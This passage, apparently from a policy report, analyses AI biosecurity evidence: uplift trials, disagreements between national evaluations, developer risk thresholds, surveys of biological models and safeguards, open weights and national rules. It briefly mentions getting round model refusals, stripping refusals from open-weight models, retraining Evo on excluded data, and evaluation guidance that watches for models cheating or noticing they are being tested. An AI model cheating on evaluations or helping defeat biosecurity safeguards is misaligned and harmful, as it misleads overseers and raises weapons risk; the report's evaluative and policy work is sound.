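The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one. The trial was also easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The models' safety classifiers, which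 block dangerous exchanges, were turned off, so the trial did not test how well such filters work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own organization, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants worked entirely on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between access to chatbots and access to only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long problem each, with or without chatbots. The study used eight sets of tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours.

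Access to chatbots a little more than tripled accuracy, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with chatbots beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

These results also have weaknesses. Six of the eight sets are written questions, and their answers come from the group of ten. The study counted people as having no trouble with AI safeguards if they did not mention any, which is weaker evidence than a direct test. On one long problem, the chatbots gave no advantage (a score of 0.53 with them, 0.58 without). The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what a chatbot could have added.

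### From a study to a rule

The two studies are compatible because they looked at different stages of an attempt, which, under the risk formula used earlier, must get through every stage to succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots had made the reading, reasoning and planning much easier. Hong and colleagues found that the hands-on laboratory work was still hard for novices in mid-2025.

A regulator who had seen only the laboratory trial could reasonably leave chatbots largely alone and focus on physical controls, such as checks on DNA orders. For a regulator who had seen only the computer-based study, the obvious step would be to limit advanced biology functions to vetted users and demand proof that AI safeguards work.

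The burden of proof matters as much as the choice of study. Take two simple rules, both invented:

| Rule | Regulator who reads Hong and colleagues | Regulator who reads Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model if a study shows a significant rise in novices' success | No restriction | Restriction |
| Restrict a model unless a study rules out a doubling of novices' success | Restriction, since the plausible range reaches 2.62 | Restriction |

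Under the second rule, the regulators agree even though they have read different evidence. Two countries that want the same outcome may therefore gain more by agreeing on who has to prove what than by agreeing on the study.

Newer models have long since surpassed those in both studies. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic stated in August 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Users' skills are changing too. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so novices could gain a good deal just by learning to use a chatbot better.

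The delay is a problem for any rule that relies on uplift studies. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared six months later, when companies were already selling newer models. This is presumably one reason developers seldom run such studies. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one such trial among seven leading developers. In that trial, run by Anthropic, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a written plan, some with help from a model without its safeguards.

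### Why two evaluations of the same model disagree

The best evidence on whether test results can be compared across countries comes from a network of government institutes (NAAIMES), which has published three joint tests. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), described the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test in ten languages, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of AI agents.

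| Joint test | Led by | Subject | What it showed about comparing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One open-weight model on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | Institutes that ran the same test got scores up to nine points apart |
| February 2025 | Singapore | AI safeguards of two open-weight models, for example against requests about crime or private data | AI safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and automated grading needed human checks |
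| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Agents faced with fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking tasks | Automated graders disagreed with people on about a quarter of the fraud and leak tasks |

The three show, step by step, where two evaluations begin to differ. None of them measured biological risk, but most of the steps would be the same for a biological test.

Whether results can be compared across countries depends first on the choice of test, including whether a person is involved. On one set of molecular biology questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model alone scored 0.49, experts 0.33, and novices using models 0.25. Two institutes using these same questions would reach opposite conclusions about whether AI outperforms experts if one tested the model alone and the other tested novices using it.

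Two tests of "the same model" may not test the same system, because a company may offer successive versions under one name and a provider may run a compressed copy that costs less and performs a little worse. The pilot's organisers list both among the small differences that can change a score.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning how testers draw out a model's abilities. On the pilot's reading test, the American institute wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. The British and Singaporean institutes used basic instructions and got 73.3 and 77.5. All three figures are correct, but the American one is closer to what the model can do, while the others are perhaps closer to what an ordinary user would get. For biosecurity the higher figure is usually more relevant, because a determined attacker will try more than once.

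AI safeguards can raise or lower a model's score, depending on how a test treats refusals. When Zhang and colleagues ran models alone on one long problem, they gave a refusal zero points, so a cautious model looked less capable. In the Network's test of agents, a model that refused a malicious request passed. An institute therefore has to decide whether to measure what a model can do or what it will do for a member of the public. The gap between the two has grown as companies add safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with additional safeguards in Fable for biology and other risky subjects. Safeguards also change after release. An August update to Fable 5 reduced wrongful blocks of ordinary biology questions by about 85%, so tests with the safeguards on could have given different results in July and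 September.

Test results vary somewhat with language. Vij and colleagues found that the share of acceptable responses in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. In Mandarin, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, they tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. A grader who looks for explicit refusals could easily misjudge such answers.

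Grading caused the clearest error in the pilot. Singapore first reported 89.9% on the mathematics test, while the other two institutes had about 95 and 96%. The three traced the gap to the way software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Open-ended answers are harder to mark. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the test of agents, the two AI models used as graders disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were too lenient for most languages. The agents had also run into bugs in the test environment in 13 to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed.

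Last, uplift is a difference, so it depends on what people can do without the model. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and might have beaten the novices with more time. On the problem for which every participant received the key paper, the chatbot had less to add because the control group had better material. The same chatbot may therefore add more in a country whose language has little good scientific material online.

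Small differences of this kind can decide whether a rule applies. Suppose Heron, the invented chatbot that scored 62% on an agreed test, was tested with its AI safeguards off. A second institute uses a plainer prompt, which lowers the score by nine points, to 53%. Nine points is about the gap between the highest and lowest scores on the pilot's reading test. The second institute also keeps the safeguards on. Heron refuses one question in ten, and the institute counts each refusal as wrong. If the refusals are spread evenly across questions Heron would have answered correctly and incorrectly, its score falls to about 48%. Country A's threshold was 50%, so its rule would apply to Heron on the first result but not the second.

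Much of this can be fixed. After the three institutes in the pilot compared their work, their mathematics scores were within 1.6 points of one another. But the later joint tests are weaker evidence than their name suggests that institutes can reproduce each other's results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, which Singapore then ran and scored with its own tools. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

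Mutual recognition would require more than this, since an institute that has never run a test cannot easily judge whether another has run it well. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues wrote that they had found no published exercise after it.

### What the Network has agreed on

The Network has turned to written guidance instead of further joint tests. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on the automated testing of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the draft as voluntary advice for the technical staff of developers, users and independent evaluators, and invited comments until the end of March. By July the Network had finished its own document, which builds on the NIST draft and adds advice for independent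 evaluators.

A leading country wrote down what it did, and within six months nine other members had joined it in a common version. This supports acting first, at least on test methods. The text imposes no obligations, which helped. The common version may be adopted less readily outside the Network, which does not include China. The US government says in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it aims to reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence" through its participation.

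The guidance itself, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* on automated evaluation, follows the order in which an evaluator works:

1. Decide what question the test should answer, and define the ability to be measured.
2. Choose existing tests that measure it, and check that they are not so easy that all leading models score alike.
3. Fix the procedure. Try out prompts and settings on one part of the questions, and use a separate part for the final score.
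4. Record the settings, including the provider, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether AI safeguards are on or off, with the reason for that choice.
5. Check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers.
6. Start with small runs, keep full logs and read them. Look for bugs, for models that cheat and for signs that a model has noticed that it is being tested.
7. Report the margin of uncertainty.

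This deals with most of the causes of disagreement listed above, but mainly by making them visible. Someone who saw Heron score 62% in one report and 48% in another would at least see why the scores differ.

For biology, the third step can make the final score imprecise. The Network suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for that score as a starting point. If Heron's test has 200 questions, that leaves about 50, and a score of 62% on 50 questions has a margin of error from about 49 to 75%, which includes both country A's threshold of 50% and country B's of 70%. The Network says that these shares are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. But good questions about dangerous biology have to be written by experts, so the sets tend to be small.

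The second step also fits biology poorly. The Network tells evaluators to begin with a survey of public tests, but some of the tests that matter most for biosecurity cannot be public, and the guidance does not cover how to build new ones.

Researchers at Princeton University who criticised the American draft also urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective from accuracy. Reliability seems especially important for novices in biology, who may not recognise a chatbot's errors. An average score does not show whether those errors are rare slips or whether the model gives a different answer each time.

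The more serious gap is that the guidance leaves out red-teaming, agents, uplift studies, expert assessment and the interpretation of results. In biosecurity, these provide most of the evidence for a decision, though in many fields they would be refinements. Only an uplift study could have shown that strong exam results did not turn into success in the lab, and only red-teaming shows whether a capable model's safeguards would hold against someone who means harm. Developers' own practice reflects this. For one of its models, Anthropic lists seven sets of biological tasks, followed by an uplift trial, expert red-teaming, and red-teaming with CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests advanced models.

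Automated tests are still useful for sorting models. If a model does badly on a well-run set of questions, there is little point in an eight-week trial. According to AISI's summary of a companion piece, France's institute similarly advises starting with light tests and going deeper only if the results give a reason to. But a regulator with only the common guidance could tell which models deserve a closer look, not which ones to restrict. Beyond its planned work on agents, the Network has said only that it may cover the other subjects, so a government that waited for common methods on all of them would have no assurance that they will be written. The EU's code of practice, which supports a legal duty to evaluate, already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

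### Secrecy against repeatability

Results are hard to make reproducible when the subject matter is dangerous. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. Members hold that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but the document lists what to share and what to withhold among the open questions.

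Publishing a test damages it, because models may learn the answers in training and people can look them up. During the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to one set early. Canada's institute argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test's questions substantially reduces the risk of contamination. In biology, publishing detailed questions and answers could also instruct an attacker.

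ISED, the Canadian department that published the institute's advice, counts the governments in the Network among the trusted recipients who may see information withheld from the public. The developer may receive detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that it can fix the problems. This sharing could work well among governments that trust one another.

Institutes outside that circle may be unable to explain differences in their results, and the pilot shows how large those differences could be. Singapore's first mathematics score was more than six points too low. The three institutes traced the error by exchanging code and output logs and reading the transcripts together, which they could do freely because the questions were school mathematics. If the test had been a secret one on biology, and the others had not trusted the institute with its contents, they would have seen a lower score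 and been unable to find the bug. They might have concluded that the model was weaker than it is, or that the other government was hiding something.

One partial remedy is for two institutes to first run an open, harmless test and compare everything, which would give each some confidence in the other's equipment and scoring. But this would not show how each handles refusals, because models seldom refuse harmless questions. Another is for the institute that owns the secret questions to test another country's model and return only the scores. The other country would then have to accept a result it could not check, and if the model were unreleased, it would first have to give a foreign government access. No existing proposal allows both a full check by an outsider and full secrecy for the owner of the questions.

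A non-governmental working group is trying to make progress on the part of this work that requires no secret information. The group, which focuses on the technical side of biological capability evaluations, was set up by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation whose staff took part in the study by Zhang and colleagues, gives technical advice. The group is meant to bring together organisations that develop or run such evaluations from the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and China, a leading AI country that is not in the Network.

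Its members will compare evaluation methods that are already public, agree on terms and draw up a minimum reporting baseline, meaning a list of what every report of a biological evaluation should contain. This is meant to keep readers from attributing to a model differences that come from how it was tested. The members also plan to identify the conditions under which two results are comparable, and to separate what a test establishes about a model's ability from the conclusions about risk that it supports. That last task is close to interpreting results, which the Network left aside.

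Such a baseline would have shown at once why the laboratory trial and the computer-based study differ. It would not have revealed Singapore's bug, because the fault was in the software, not in anything a report would normally state. Reporting under it will be voluntary, and the group has so far announced a programme but no results. Perhaps most promisingly, Chinese and Western evaluators could adopt the same reporting habits without sharing dangerous questions or waiting for political talks between their governments.

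### One set of tests, more than one threshold

Even if tests were perfectly comparable, governments would still have to decide what result is bad enough to act on. Anthropic's judgements in 2026 show how much discretion that decision involves, since they come from one company using one set of tests.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers help with existing weapons, and the higher, CB-2, covers help with novel ones. In its account of *Claude Fable 5* and the less restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that Mythos 5 without AI safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and again concluded that the model was below CB-2.

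MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that this conclusion depends mostly on tests run by people. No score settled it. Experts and non-experts had tried to get useful help from the model, and it had fallen short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and calibrating its confidence in its own technical advice. Another panel could have watched the same sessions and set the threshold differently. The Network's guidance does not cover these kinds of test.

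Anthropic had changed the wording of the higher threshold a few months before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to refer to a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model crosses it if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification and not a change of substance. On a plain reading, however, a model that gave such a team substantial help but could not replace a leading specialist would cross the old threshold and not the new one.

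Suppose two governments received Anthropic's complete file on Mythos 5. One might decide that significant help to well-resourced attackers, together with a judgement that the company itself finds unclear, is enough to require vetted access. The other might decide not to restrict a model until it can replace the specialists. They would agree on what the tests had measured, but more testing would not settle their disagreement about how much risk to accept and who should have to prove their case when the evidence is unclear. Leading countries that delay their own rules until common tests produce a common threshold could therefore finish all the technical work without getting one.

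## Surveys of where the models, suppliers and safeguards are

A government can enforce its threshold only against developers it has some power over. How much of the risk this covers depends on where developers build their models, how they release them, and what users who are refused in one country can find in another.

### Who builds biological AI models

Bloomfield and colleagues supported their case for starting with the United States by counting where researchers who publish biological AI models work. They used the most comprehensive database of these models available in 2024, which covered 90 models from 60 publications. Its compilers had searched the research literature, the leaderboards of common tests and the most downloaded protein models. Bloomfield and colleagues excluded one publication that had appeared only on a newsletter's website and looked up the authors' workplaces for the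 other 59 by hand.

Of these publications, 83% had an author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. The share was 58% for the United States, 19% for the United Kingdom, and 14% each for China and Germany. These shares overlap because authors in different countries often work together. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had a US author. One of the other two was a modified version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

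The count probably overstates how much an American rule would cover. It includes every publication with at least one US author, even though a co-author in another country could release the same model from there. The count also covers few publications, and China's 14% is only about eight of them.

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, is a much broader survey. The group started with about 34,000 candidate papers, used language models to filter them and extract details, and identified 1,196 biological AI models released since September 2024. Researchers reviewed the 72 most notable by hand. The United States and China together now account for a majority of the models. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland have far fewer, and many other countries have a handful each.

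China trailed the United Kingdom in the 2024 count and is now one of the two leaders. Some of that change may come from the method, because Epoch AI searched more widely and recorded where organisations are headquartered, not where the authors work. It had headquarters locations for only about 72% of the models. The American share is higher among the notable models, where companies are prominent, while universities produce most of the rest. About 29% of the models with known origins involve organisations from more than one country, so a single project may fall under two sets of rules.

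The newer data also weaken the case for one of the two triggers that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for compulsory tests, training with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI found estimates for some biological models, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, so even the largest was only a hundredth of the threshold. Epoch AI thinks that data limit progress in this field more than computing power does. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* had already warned that thresholds based on computing power might miss dangerous tools. The other trigger, training on especially sensitive data, would therefore have to identify almost all the models that need testing.

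### Which tools are worrying

Most of these models help with ordinary research, so their number is a poor measure of danger. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the worrying ones. They defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and collected 1,131 tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 of those to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. They gave each of the 57 a combined score for those capabilities and for how mature and available the tool was.

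In RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the full set of tools came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The index rated 13 of them "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (should be assessed case by case). The other 29 called for no immediate action.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that eight of the 13 high-risk tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Availability was part of the index's score, so a capable tool that anyone could download was more likely to be rated Red. The figure therefore can't show that dangerous tools are more open than others. The 23% that scored Red is also a share of a hand-picked set, so it doesn't show how many of the other thousand tools would score Red.

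A government deciding whether to act alone would benefit most from knowing how many of the 13 tools its own developers made. Outsiders can't work this out. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index neither names the 13 tools nor maps which national rules cover them. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the tools most useful for misuse. RAND plans an observatory that would give the public summaries and trusted governments detailed assessments, which would let those governments count their own developers' tools privately.

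### How many have AI safeguards

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any AI safeguards. The survey is probably Epoch AI's earlier database. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov described that database as covering more than 360 models, fewer than 3% of which had AI safeguards. They had prioritized recent models that were especially capable, large or influential, and found that the most capable ones tended to have more protection.

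In Epoch AI's larger survey, the overall share of models with AI safeguards is almost the same, at 3.2%. The share is 95% among leading general-purpose models, which make up more than half of the models with safeguards, and 1.4% among the others, or fewer than 20 of nearly 1,200. Only 3% of all the models came with a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous capabilities before release.

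The true share of models with safeguards may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI's staff checked by hand every model recorded as having safeguards, but not every model recorded as having none, and some developers may have described their safeguards outside the paper. Many models may not need safeguards. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that researchers still lack basic measurements of what biological models can do, so nobody knows how many of the models without safeguards should concern regulators.

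General-purpose models mostly rely on filters that check requests and answers, and on limits on who may use the model. Biological models rarely have such filters. Their makers more often adjust the model after training or leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, but anyone with the weights can reverse both precautions.

### American and Chinese general-purpose models

General-purpose models come from far fewer developers. Stanford University's AI Index counted 50 top-tier American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025, according to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*.

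CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its overall ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. A few weeks before the assessment, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

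CAISI's published results contain no separate score for biological capability. The closest substitutes are two tests of general science, shown here with a cybersecurity test for contrast. The figures are percentages, and the science scores have margins of two to three points.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
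| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on software) | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

In cybersecurity, the best American model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. In science, the gap is five to nine points on one test and very small on the other. These results are weak evidence that Chinese models have nearly caught up in biology, because differences between models are hard to measure when scores are above 90%, and because exam questions test little of the planning and judgement on which Anthropic based its own risk decisions. But they don't suggest that a user who switched to GLM-5.2 would lose much scientific knowledge.

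The difference in AI safeguards is clearer. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Publicly known tricks for getting round refusals did not help much, and often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were right.

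The comparison was also uneven. CAISI tested the American models through the companies' own services, with their filters on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai's service might block more. CAISI's set-up is still realistic for someone who downloads the model, and can even understate the risk, because that person can also remove the model's refusals.

Newer models have appeared since. In July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it outperformed GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days. The institutes did not test its biology capabilities.

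Chinese developers publish rather little about their safety testing. Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation that helped set up the working group on biological evaluations, found that only five of ten leading developers in China had reported safety evaluation results with any release in the past year. The figure comes from a September 2026 opinion column in The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. A developer counted if it had published results with a single release, and those results did not have to concern biology. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results, but foreign regulators cannot rely on unpublished results.

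In September, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that GLM-5.3 was coming out in stages (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026), which suggests more care. Concordia AI also runs its own tests. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced a platform that compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four subjects, one of which is biology. The platform is a useful check on CAISI, an agency of one of the two rival governments.

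Some companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral came last, even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. An American rule would therefore have weak practices to address at home, even before any users considered switching to foreign models.

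### Why open weights weaken national rules

A government can regulate a closed model for as long as people use it. If testers find a new danger after release, the company can add a filter or close suspicious accounts. The last good opportunity to regulate an open-weight model is just before publication, because afterwards the developer can withdraw its own copy but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

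Licences are a weak safeguard for open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence forbade it. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's protections when they retrain it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests may not detect the change. Because countries have no common standard for releasing models, one company may freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

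The best-known biological case is Evo, a genome model whose developers published its weights, as academics normally do. They had left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Within weeks of the release, other scientists retrained the model on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses came from a harmless family, and the retraining is not evidence that the resulting model could do anything dangerous. It does show that leaving data out protects a published model only until someone retrains it on that data. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a regulator has to judge an open model partly by what others could easily turn it into.

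Developers still filter training data as a precaution. Epoch AI lists Evo's successor, Evo 2, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 among the models with filtered data. Developers also routinely retrain existing models. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 models, about one in five, started from an existing model, including 58 that started from ESM-2. A rule that applied to a few such base models before publication would affect many models built from them, though it is too late for ESM-2.

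How open the field is depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues describe most biological AI tools as open-weight, while Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23% of the models it surveyed. But 58% of those models come with the code needed to run them, and 46% with their training data. Since most are small, a competent group could often rebuild one from its code and data. Only 3.8% are available solely through an interface the developer controls, which is where a national rule works best.

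Control over data may last longer than control over models. Restoring a model's missing ability requires the missing data, which were easy to get for Evo because genomes of harmless viruses are public. New data linking a virus's genes to how well it spreads would be harder to replace, and Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the US government to set out good practice for sharing them. A country that produces such data can restrict access to them whatever other countries do with their models, at least until someone abroad runs the same experiments.

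### What this implies about displacement

These surveys show where users could go if a model or supplier refused them, which sets an upper limit on how many could switch. None of the surveys followed actual users, so the number who would switch can only be guessed.

For **closed general-purpose models**, displacement probably starts low and rises with time. If the United States bound all its developers, someone refused by one American company would be refused by the others too, and would have to turn to a foreign model. Foreign models are six to eight months behind, so the newest capabilities would have no close substitute until those models caught up.

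If American companies restrict a capability from the day it appears and an open foreign model matches it seven months later, a substitute is available for 53 of the first 60 months. Average displacement over those five years is about 44% if half of refused users switch when they can, and about 71% if 80% do. In the earlier worked example, acting alone stopped being better than waiting when displacement reached about 67%. A strict rule could therefore be better or worse than waiting, depending on how persistent would-be attackers are. Either way, it provides some months of protection for each new capability, which a government could use to prepare defences or negotiate.

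Switching takes some effort too. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few individuals own, so most people would use a copy hosted by Z.ai or another company. A government can regulate the hosts that do business in its territory.

For **open-weight models**, an American rule would achieve much less. The most capable ones are Chinese, and *Red Lines (2026)*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish highly capable systems. If the United States barred its companies from publishing weights, would-be attackers could download a Chinese model that is at least as good, so almost all misuse would move to Chinese models. China is the leading country here, and a Chinese rule on publication would protect Americans more than an American one. It would have to cover every developer, because restraint by six of seven would change little.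 At present, this is the part of the problem where the United States would achieve least by acting first and most by reaching an agreement with China. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that limits are in both countries' interest.

**Small biological models** are the hardest to judge. Their developers are spread across 76 countries, so most tools presumably have a near equivalent abroad, and restricting those tools in one country would mainly inconvenience its own researchers. Some of the few high-risk tools, however, may do things that no other public tool can. A strict rule could be quite effective for those if it applied before release. After release it would do little, because the people able to use a specialist tool for harm are also the most able to find a copy abroad or retrain something similar.

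That could change as general-purpose models learn to operate biological tools for people who lack the skill. Bengio and colleagues say there is little research on how much this helps novices. If it helps a lot, novices would depend on the general-purpose model as well as the tool, so a rule for closed models would indirectly limit the use of biological tools made in countries with no rule. That limit would last only until an open-weight model could operate the tools equally well. The next obstacle would then be turning a design into DNA, and many of the companies that make DNA to order are in China.

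## What has happened as countries set different rules

By late 2026 the leading AI countries had each made their own arrangements for dangerous models, without waiting for a common biology threshold. The results so far partly test whether other governments copy a leader, as supporters of acting first expect, and whether companies and users move to wherever the rules are laxest, as supporters of harmonisation expect.

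### The rules in late 2026

The table covers rules on AI models but not laws on DNA orders. "Danger threshold" means the point at which a covered model is risky enough to need action, not the size or type of model a rule covers.

| Place | Models covered | Who tests | Biology named? | Danger threshold | After a bad result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | "Covered frontier models" | Federal agencies, by agreement with developers | Not in the 2026 order | Classified, for cyber abilities only | No fixed consequence; an export order in June 2026 | Voluntary on paper |
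| California | General models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Developer | Yes | Developer's own | Developer follows its published plan | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York | Almost as in California | Developer | Yes | Developer's own | As in California | From January 2027 |
| EU | General-purpose models trained with over 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code; the Commission may also test | Yes, in the code | Developer's own, under the code | Developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can restrict or recall the model | Act yes, code no |
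| UK | Advanced models whose developers agree | AI Security Institute | Yes, in the institute's work | None public | Institute advises the developer | No |
| China | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Developer, before a regulator's review | Yes, in guidance | Pass rates on content tests | No launch until the developer fixes the problem | Service rules yes, framework no |
| South Korea | Models trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | Developer | Not in the Act | None in the Act | Developer must reduce the risk; a ministry can order corrections | Yes, with a grace period for fines |

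The EU imposes the heaviest duties. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The same duties apply to foreign developers that offer such a model in the EU and to developers that publish the model's weights.

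The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign must always assess four risks, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act. Signing doesn't prove good practice, since Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index.

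The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't test models or approve releases. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Congress may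 override parts of both laws. A bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026 proposed temporarily suspending certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up an incident response system and report to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum is too small to deter a leading developer, so the law's effect will depend on whether companies want good relations with the ministry.

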